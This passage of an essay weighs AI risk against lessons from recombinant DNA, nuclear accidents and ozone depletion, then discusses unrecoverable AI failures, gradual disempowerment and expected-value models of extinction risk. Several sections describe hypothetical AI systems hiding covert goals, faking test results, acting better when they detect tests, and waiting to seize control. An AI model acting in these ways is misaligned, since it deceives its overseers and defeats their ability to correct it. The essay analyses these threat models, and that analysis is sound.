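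Biologists working with recombinant DNA were far more cautious from the start. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He cancelled the experiment after colleagues feared that the bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic. Scientists then observed a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, banned six kinds of experiment and allowed others only under containment. The more dangerous of those it allowed required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

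Researchers next tested whether the fears were justified. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the laboratory bacteria, which all died within days. Scientists also tried to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. The NIH gradually relaxed its rules, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment outright. A minority of scientists disputed that the test results were reassuring, and Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that researchers had an interest in ending the controversy.

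They drew five strategies from these histories, and the strategies work best together. Regulators limit the damage an error could do, err on the side of caution while they know little, test the danger deliberately, set priorities among the many things that could go wrong, and learn from whatever goes wrong anyway. As they learn more, they tighten or loosen the original precautions.

This supports neither plain trial and error nor plain prohibition. Morone and Woodhouse think trial and error works well only when errors are bearable and people find out about them fairly soon. The biologists made sure errors would be bearable before they risked making any. A permanent ban would have stopped their research, which proved much safer than people had feared. A strict ban can also become unworkable. In 1958 Congress banned every food additive that causes cancer in animals, however weakly. As chemists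 learned to detect ever smaller traces, they found questionable substances in virtually all foods, and officials could rarely apply the rule.

If AI developers followed the biologists' example, they would release a new kind of system under tight limits, try hard to make it fail, and loosen the limits as the results came in. But Morone and Woodhouse warn that recombinant DNA was their easiest case, because scientists could contain the organisms and test the worst outcomes in a laboratory. They also attribute part of America's good record to luck, and part to harm that had not yet appeared. The record is also good partly because it covers only the United States. It leaves out the deaths in Bhopal, India, where a leak from a pesticide plant of the American company Union Carbide killed several thousand people in 1984. Morone and Woodhouse call the leak the worst civilian technological disaster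 in history.

### The price of Chernobyl

Nuclear engineers could not learn by letting reactors melt down, so American regulators first tried to ensure that a meltdown would hurt few people. They had reactors built in remote places or inside strong, nearly gas-tight buildings. In 1966, utilities ordered reactors about six times as powerful as the largest in operation a few years earlier, and nobody could guarantee that the buildings would contain a melted core. Regulators then turned to preventing meltdowns, which meant anticipating every sequence of failures that might cause one.

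The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, followed a sequence of failures that nobody had foreseen. Maintenance workers shut off a water supply by mistake, and a relief valve stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. Operators then turned off the emergency supply because they thought the reactor held too much water. By the time they realised their mistake, more than two hours later, much of the core was severely damaged. The reactor building held, and people within 50 miles received, on average, less than 1 per cent of a year's natural background radiation. Morone and Woodhouse found the accident ambiguous, because the reactor had withstood a remarkable series of errors but the attempt to foresee every dangerous sequence had failed.

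Seven years later, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning could supply emergency power after a blackout. They disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems for the test, according to Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, written the following year. The two put the death toll at 31 or more and thought that perhaps 200 people would eventually die.

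Most later estimates are far higher. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. *Estimates of the Cancer Burden in Europe from Radioactive Fallout from the Chernobyl Accident* (Cardis et al., 2006) estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace's *The Chernobyl Catastrophe* (2006) estimated about 93,000 fatal cancers.

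These estimates cover different populations and rest on different assumptions about small doses of radiation. Counting cancer patients cannot show which estimate is right, because the extra deaths would be too few to detect. For example, if fallout gave each of 500 million people a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal cancer, it would kill 10,000 of them. If about a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, the same group would have 100 million other cancer deaths.

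The political reaction to nuclear accidents was easier to observe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and shut their last reactors in 1990. Germany sped up its exit after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and shut its last reactors in 2023. Rising costs also contributed to the industry's decline, and American utilities had been cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. Morone and Woodhouse cite government studies in which the labour needed to build each kilowatt of capacity rose from 3.5 hours in the early 1970s to a projected 13 to 18 by the mid-1980s, partly because of added safety requirements.

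Where nuclear plants closed or never opened, people often burned coal and gas instead, and the smoke killed some of them. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the phase-out. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang) estimated that the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.

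By comparison, if the accident killed 93,000 people, as Greenpeace estimates, and each lost 20 years of life, the total is less than 2 million years. The larger figure, for the retreat from nuclear power, depends on how many reactors governments would otherwise have built and what those reactors would have replaced, so it could be far off. But even if it is ten times too high, the retreat did much more harm than the radiation.

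People who favour accepting some accidents can reasonably conclude that the public overreacted and that this did terrible harm. But the same figures also weaken their case. An engineer in 1980 who predicted that the benefits of nuclear power would far outweigh one Chernobyl might have been right about the radiation and still wrong about the total, because the accident prevented many of those benefits. Anyone who justifies a risky AI release by the good that AI will do later should therefore subtract whatever good would be lost if a disaster turned the public against it, whether or not the public would be right.

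### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more radical lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody expects and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Reactor operators may have only minutes to respond to a failure, whereas a problem at a university, which is also complex, can wait for days.

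Extra safety equipment may not help, because it adds parts that can interact. Nichols and Wildavsky found examples in American nuclear plants. Security checks delayed experts who needed to enter Three Mile Island during the accident. Plants also installed shock absorbers, called snubbers, to protect pipes from earthquakes. They installed so many that one inspector complained that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". These made the pipes harder to inspect and put them under more strain in normal use.

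Perrow also thought that such systems make impossible demands on managers, because operators need the freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens but must also follow central orders exactly when there is no time for discussion. He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what people would lose without it, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict recombinant DNA research, and keep and improve aviation, dams and chemical plants. Deaths from coal smoke seriously weaken his case against nuclear power, since the alternative was more dangerous than it looked.

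A group at the University of California, Berkeley, answered him by studying organisations that seemed to do what he considered impossible. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, often at night. Officers normally give the orders, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and reward people who admit mistakes. Researchers in this school often cite a seaman whose commander commended him for reporting that he had lost a tool on deck, even though planes had to divert while the crew searched for it.

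These organisations learn from small errors in order to prevent large ones. But Morone and Woodhouse doubted that many industries could copy them. They considered air traffic control, another of the group's examples, an exception because controllers have nearly complete information and there are few ways to go wrong. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear on the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

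The dispute is hard to settle because both sides expect long periods without a disaster. The high-reliability research suggests that careful organisations can run dangerous systems much more safely than Perrow expected. But the organisations it describes had generous budgets and years of experience with equipment that changed slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, under pressure from competitors.

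### What the record cannot contain

All these histories come from a world that survived its dangerous technologies. If people on each of 1,000 planets developed ten technologies, each with a 10 per cent chance of wiping them out, people on about 350 planets would survive. Historians there would find that none of the ten had ended civilisation. They might infer that people always survive such technologies, and so badly underestimate the risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect an "anthropic shadow".

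The effect does not distort the evidence about smaller disasters. Plane crashes leave plenty of people alive to count them, so the fall in aviation deaths is real. The problem arises when someone uses a good record with recoverable failures to argue that an unrecoverable one is unlikely. Near misses, such as the one in Wisconsin, are better evidence of that risk than the absence of a nuclear war.

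Most of the accidents were also confined to one place. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe, but people could leave the worst areas, and the rest of the world could send help and study the accident. Wildavsky, who wanted nuclear power to be tried, wrote in 1979 that he would limit it if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted society to have other energy sources to fall back on.

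Ozone depletion is a better guide to failures that happen everywhere at once. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators since the 1930s, and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that the gases were drifting up to the stratosphere, which could take ten years, and destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Other scientists tested parts of the theory with weather balloons and laboratory lamps, and the United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had direct evidence of harm. In 1987, two years after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to cut production worldwide.

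A flaw in a widely used AI model would resemble CFCs more than a plane crash. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, whereas a developer can withdraw a model within hours, though only if it still controls every copy.

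## Which AI failures could not be corrected afterwards?

A developer can correct many AI failures by withdrawing the model. This works only while people can switch the system off and manage without it. They would lose that ability in a single failure if an AI system took control and defended itself. They could also lose it gradually, as many smaller failures weakened society, or as people handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

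### The first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because they can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and are still in charge. Human extinction would leave nobody to investigate the cause, the way engineers did after the Comet crashes by testing another fuselage in a water tank.

Bostrom's point applies to asteroids and engineered viruses as well as AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used it in an argument about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time for the "first critical try", the first attempt with a system so powerful that a serious mistake would kill everyone.

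Yudkowsky allows that human scientists might overcome every alignment difficulty on his list if they had 100 years and unlimited retries, as they usually do in science. He illustrates the value of retries with neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Most researchers once built these networks with a mathematical function called the sigmoid. A much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better, but researchers took decades to find it, test it and persuade others to use it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment may also have simple, robust solutions, but that developers won't know them when they need them.

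Developers will have had plenty of practice with weaker systems before they build one that could take control. The argument therefore depends on how much of what they learned will still hold for that system. If a bank clerk has a spotless record but has only ever handled petty cash, her manager can infer little about what she would do alone in an open vault, because a patient thief would also have behaved honestly so far.

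The comparison assumes that an AI system might want what is in the vault. The usual reason for thinking so is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a thought experiment, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an advanced AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The example shows how a harmless goal could lead to a harmful plan, but not how likely a real system is to form one.

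Even if AI's abilities improve steadily, as OpenAI expects, its behaviour could change suddenly. In an invented example, suppose a system aims to seize control, its chance of succeeding rises from zero by one percentage point a week, and it won't try until that chance reaches 80 per cent. Its developers would see a well-behaved system for 79 weeks. In the eightieth week it would try to seize control, and it would probably succeed.

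### Would anyone see it coming?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, responded to an example much like this one. He pointed out that it assumes the system cares only about escaping and taking over. He believes that if alignment fails and models become inclined to pursue covert goals, researchers will be able to observe and track that inclination. OpenAI has already found some of it in experiments. If researchers fail to deal with it, he expects bad consequences in the real world well before any model could take over.

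This is plausible because an AI can act on most bad goals in small ways as well as large ones. A coding model that prioritises appearing to succeed over succeeding will probably fake a test result long before it could seize a data centre, and somebody will probably catch it.

Barak also doubts that the system would be a single actor. Companies run many copies of each model, and several companies may release models of similar ability. Even if every copy calculated correctly whether to attempt an escape, he thinks people would detect some of the attempts. For example, if 500 systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be more than 99 per cent.

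The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the systems are independent. Copies of one model are likely to make the same decision in the same situation, so if one waits, the others may too. Models from different companies would be more likely to expose each other, although their developers train them on much of the same data.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers will address before they put AI to high-stakes use. They note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI also helps people detect deception. Many defences are outside the model, so a deceptive system would have to get past several.

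Both replies require people to distinguish systems that behave well from systems that only appear to. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. This is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect systems to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone gives them major ones, because a system that could distinguish a trial from real work might pass every trial.

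The same findings give Barak some support, because researchers noticed the problem in models that were still too weak to take over. Some models had even mentioned the test in their written reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without plotting against the people who run it, since it may have seen thousands of similar tests in its training data. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, which also fits Barak's prediction that visible trouble will come before anything irreversible.

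Developers will probably get some warning before a system could take control. But Yudkowsky's argument could still hold if they detect 20 deceptive systems and miss the next. Each time they train a model to stop the misbehavior they detect, they may also be teaching it to misbehave undetected. Barak's case is strongest if researchers keep some detection methods out of training, so that models can't learn to evade them.

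People who expect containment to fail eventually can still prepare for the failure. One commenter discussing the online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* borrows the idea of a core catcher from nuclear engineering. A core catcher is a concrete floor beneath a reactor, shaped to divide melted fuel into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction. It needs no pumps or operators, so it can work after everything else has failed.

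The commenter suggests that governments could keep records of all large computing centres, inspect them, and have a plan to reach and disconnect any that a rogue system was using. This would work only if the system needed special hardware and could not quickly move beyond anyone's reach. The commenter concedes that no plan would help against a system that could do anything.

### Can people correct mistakes fast enough?

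A failure that people notice may still become unrecoverable if the danger grows faster than they can respond. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time of this horizon at about four months. A month earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

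At that rate, the horizon doubles 4.5 times in 18 months, growing by a factor of 2<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 23. A developer whose best model could handle ten-hour tasks would then have one that could handle tasks of about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

Legislatures often need longer than that. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first of them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported. In Illinois, the audits required by the state's AI law start in 2028. Anyone who discovered a new danger in June 2026 and relied on the EU's high-risk duties to address it would have had to wait 18 months.

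This comparison overstates how slow correction has to be. Those duties were never meant to stop an AI takeover, and other parts of the Act already apply. Developers can also withdraw a faulty model without waiting for a law. Slow laws are most dangerous when the developer can't fix the problem or doesn't want to, for instance because its competitors would gain.

The factor of 23 is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would multiply the horizon by about 70 in 18 months. The doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which would multiply it by only 6. In May 2026, METR said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few suitable tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the best models have improved since.

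A horizon 23 times as long does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that fails half of them could not reliably carry out a conspiracy. The danger might hardly change over several doublings of the horizon, then rise sharply when a model learned to copy itself to other computers without detection. Defenders can use the better models too, so they may also get better at finding and repairing faults. But a regulator who wrote rules for today's models would end up applying them to very different ones.

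### Harms that add up

Even if no AI system takes control, society could still lose its ability to recover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are takeovers and other abrupt catastrophes, from accumulative risks, in which one further event sets off the collapse of an already weakened society. She compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate permanently.

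She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this might happen. A fault in one part spreads to the parts connected to it, as when one power station fails and overloads the others. AI systems that use one another's output can pass on errors in the same way, and each system may make the errors worse. Feedback loops can amplify the damage. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Past some threshold, even a small disturbance can push the whole system into a different state.

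Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then a cyberattack causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, perhaps fought with AI weapons.

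Accumulative risk is a serious problem for anyone who wants to accept only recoverable failures, because a failure that is recoverable today may not be after ten others. For example, a healthy society might recover from a cyberattack that would do permanent damage to one already weakened by earlier failures. A company that assesses each release separately could approve all of them without ever assessing their combined risk.

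The story is weak evidence that any of this will happen. It needs many things to go wrong together, and a detailed story can feel likely even when it isn't. If it depended on five independent developments, each with a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. But a collapse could happen in many other ways, and the developments would not be independent, because mass unemployment would make distrust and unrest more likely.

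Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its ability to recover. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic supports her claim that trouble can spread everywhere, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most countries regained much of what they had lost within a few years.

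Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She proposes separate bodies for different sectors that would share what they find. Such monitoring would be useful even if the risk were small, but it wouldn't make her hypothesis much easier to test. Researchers would still need to know which warning signs meant that society was close to a threshold, which she acknowledges is an open question.

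Shocks that a society could recover from individually can become unrecoverable if they come too close together. In an invented example, a society's full capacity to cope with trouble is 100 points. Each shock removes 30 points, and 10 points return each year until capacity is back at 100. If shocks come four years apart, the society recovers completely every time. If they come two years apart, only 20 points return between them, so each shock leaves capacity 10 points lower than the last. The eighth shock, 14 years after the first, brings capacity to zero.

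The eighth shock is no bigger than the first, so an inquiry that looked only at the final disaster would blame a kind of event that society had already survived seven times. Capacity would hold steady if shocks came three years apart, because the 30 points lost in each would return before the next. AI could cause a decline by making shocks more frequent or by slowing repairs. If only 5 points returned each year, capacity would reach zero at the eighth shock even with four years between shocks.

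The calculation assumes that people keep repairing at the same rate while their society collapses. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a similar assumption. He argues that Kasirzadeh's includes feedback that worsens the damage but none that slows it. Real people would notice the decline, argue about its causes and organise against it. If they became alarmed after the third shock and doubled the rate of repair to 20 points a year, they would stop the decline, even with a shock every two years.

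| Shock | Capacity just after it, four years apart | Two years apart | Two years apart, repairs doubled after the third shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 6 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| 7 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| 8 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The response works because people are still able to carry it out. If they waited until after the seventh shock, they would have to double repairs when their capacity was down to 10, a tenth of its original level. They might also respond badly. Jedlička expects conflict between groups that depend on AI and groups it has harmed, and a civil war would be another shock.

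### Losing influence without a disaster

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that needs no shocks. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies supply what people want because people have money, and most people earn that money by working.

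If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would lose the wages from it, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Governments would depend less on taxes from workers, so they would have less reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can more easily neglect their citizens. Governments also need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not refuse.

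People could lose control to AI systems even if no AI system seeks power. Suppose two companies compete, and one lets AI systems make its investment decisions while the other requires its board to approve each one. If the AI systems decide as well as the board and a week sooner, the slower company loses business until it drops the requirement or closes. Governments may face similar pressure from rival states. Everyone involved could help to reduce human control even if they would all prefer people to keep more of it.

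People usually rely on one institution to restrain another, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Companies can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from poverty, but they would then depend on the government, which would no longer need them.

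Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain wealthy but have less and less say over an economy that mostly serves AI systems. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can outbid them. The researchers think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete plan to prevent it.

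The comparison with oil states supports the early steps of this argument better than the later ones. It explains why a government might neglect citizens whose taxes it does not need. But oil states still have human rulers, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive for at least some decades after the economic reasons for them weaken.

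*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence that people have no realistic means of regaining. Delegating extensively to AI does not by itself meet this definition. For example, a city that lets AI control its traffic lights has not been disempowered if the council can still change the system's priorities or replace it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

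*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, objects that income workers no longer receive must go to somebody, by default the owners of companies, computers and land. AI systems might earn wages, but developers could copy them so easily that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax them. The notes conclude that economic power would become extremely concentrated but would stay with some humans.

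The notes make a similar point about politics. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If their AI systems were aligned, these people could ask for honest advice, learn that they were about to lose control, and agree to stop, which should be easier with so few people involved. The notes estimate that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

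This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little comfort to people who own no shares in an AI company. If a small group could never be removed from power, society could not recover from the failure, even though humans were still in charge. The objection also holds only if the leaders' AI systems are aligned, which Yudkowsky doubts.

According to the notes, handing decisions to AI may also not be bad in itself, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might govern better. That may be true, but a society that gave up its power to reverse the decision would have to be right about the system's alignment the first time, which is the problem Yudkowsky describes, even without a violent takeover.

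A gradual problem could leave time to respond, provided somebody notices it. People could study it as it developed, with help from better AI, whereas a takeover might be over before they understood it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have given up their authority. Researchers still need to work out how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement, and where the tipping points are.

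*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, begins to address the first problem by separating deference from disempowerment. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a tax form may lose nothing. The study examines cases where deferring distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. Researchers can look for such cases in conversations, but it is much harder to observe whether a whole government has stopped listening to its citizens.

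People might also resist the change. Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to lose power smoothly because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence at the same time. The European Union, for example, may be better able to cushion job losses because it has stronger protections for workers.

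The Luddites are a weak example for his argument, since he acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect on the machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI-assisted security force might predict and stop unrest before it could threaten the government. If they are right, protesters have a much better chance while soldiers and officials are still people who might take their side, so waiting until the loss of influence is obvious could be a serious mistake.

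A government might keep the legal authority to shut down AI but not dare to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "irreversible entanglement", in which essential services rely so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* compares this kind of dependence to Ireland's reliance on the potato. The potato had seemed an ideal crop, but many people had little else to eat when blight destroyed it.

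People can sometimes correct a system they depend on. Modern societies could hardly function without electricity, but engineers regularly replace power stations because they can shut one down while the others keep running. People could correct AI systems in the same way if they kept alternatives that did not share their flaws, and enough workers who could do the job while a system was switched off.

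## How should a small chance of unrecoverable loss be weighed against large benefits?

An unrecoverable AI failure may be very unlikely, and the benefits of AI may be very large. Economists usually compare prospects like these by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000 has an expected value of $5, and someone who bought a huge number of these tickets would win about $5 per ticket.

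Averages are a worse guide when a player can lose everything. Suppose a gambler keeps betting all her money on a coin toss that triples it if she wins and takes it all if she loses. Each toss raises the expected value of her money by half, so after ten tosses the expected value is about 58 times what she started with. But only 1 gambler in 1,024 would win all ten tosses, and the other 1,023 would be broke.

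### How small risks add up

If people face a chance p of ruin in each round, and the rounds are independent, their chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A 1 per cent risk taken 50 times leaves a 61 per cent chance of survival, and a 0.1 per cent risk taken 1,000 times leaves a 37 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds, people would need to keep the risk in each round to about 0.1 per cent.

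The risk could fall with each round of deployment. If it started at 1 per cent and people halved it after every round, the total risk would level off at about 2 per cent. Supporters of iterative deployment are in effect hoping for a decline like this, but people would have to achieve it without ever observing a case of ruin.

### A worked example

Suppose that life without AI is worth 10 units per period to some society, and that AI adds 1 (all the numbers are invented). AI also brings a 10 per cent chance, in each period, of a recoverable disaster that destroys 2 units of value, which is an average loss of 0.2. Life with AI is therefore worth 10.8 per period. People care slightly less about the future than the present, so each period counts for 0.98 times as much as the one before.

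Without AI, the total value of all periods is 10 / (1 − 0.98), or 500. With AI and no risk of unrecoverable loss, it is 540. If recoverable disasters were twice as frequent, the total would fall to 530, so AI would still be worth having. They would have to be five times as frequent, striking in half of all periods, to cancel out AI's benefits.

Now suppose AI can also cause an unrecoverable failure. Let s be the chance of surviving each period, and assume that people get the value of a period only if they survive it. The first period is then worth 10.8s, the second 10.8s<sup>2</sup> × 0.98, and so on, which adds up to:

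10.8s / (1 − 0.98s)

This equals 500 when s is about 0.9984, so AI stops being worthwhile once the unrecoverable risk passes about 0.16 per cent a period, or 1 in 626.

| Case | Unrecoverable risk per period | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 500 |
| AI | 0 | 540 |
| AI, with twice as many recoverable disasters | 0 | 530 |
| AI | 0.1% | 514 |
| AI | 0.16% | 500 |
| AI | 0.5% | 432 |
| AI | 1% | 359 |

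The limit is so low because an unrecoverable failure destroys a future worth about 500, which is as much harm as 250 of the recoverable disasters. Even a 0.16 per cent chance of such a failure in a period means an expected loss of about 0.8, which cancels out AI's net benefit for that period.

The limit depends on the assumptions. If AI added 5 units a period instead of 1, people could accept a risk of about 0.95 per cent. If they cared more about the future, so that each period counted 0.99 times as much as the one before, the limit would fall to 0.08 per cent because they would have more to lose.

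Whether the danger returns matters even more. If people faced it only once, when they launched AI, they could accept a risk of up to 7.4 per cent, since a 92.6 per cent chance of 540 is worth 500. Someone who thinks the danger ends with one successful launch can therefore accept far more risk at that launch than someone who expects the danger to return with every new generation of AI.

An optimist can reply that life without AI isn't safe either, because people might destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. Suppose there is already a 0.2 per cent risk of ruin in each period, and AI would remove it. The future without AI is then worth only about 454, and people could accept a risk of unrecoverable loss from AI of up to about 0.375 per cent, more than twice the original limit.

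Binder (2021) made a similar comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found it worrying that selfish actors who valued their own survival would be willing to take even bigger gambles.

The reply is sound if AI would remove the existing danger. If AI removed only half of it, the limit would be about 0.275 per cent. If AI made engineered viruses easier to produce, the existing danger would count against it.

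### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The figures that follow are from this working paper, which Jones later published as a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People must decide how long to run the AI, and if they survive, they keep the standard of living they have reached when they stop.

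Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing everyone's future is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so it is worth the risk. But as people get richer, they have more to live for and less need of extra money. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

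How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number that Jones writes as γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use AI for 40 years, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that time to become 55 times as rich.

If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2 per cent.

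The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. At 2 per cent a year, the danger costs people 12 per cent of consumption from the start, more than the 10 per cent they gain, so they should never switch AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones says he "completely made up" both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt AI. He considers two economic outcomes: growth of 10 per cent a year, and a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. He also considers what happens if AI cuts the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that people should accept in each case.

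| Value of γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, people would refuse infinite wealth that came with an 8 per cent risk because wellbeing has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses, an average American is at 6 today, and infinite consumption would only bring her to 7. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that improvement anyway.

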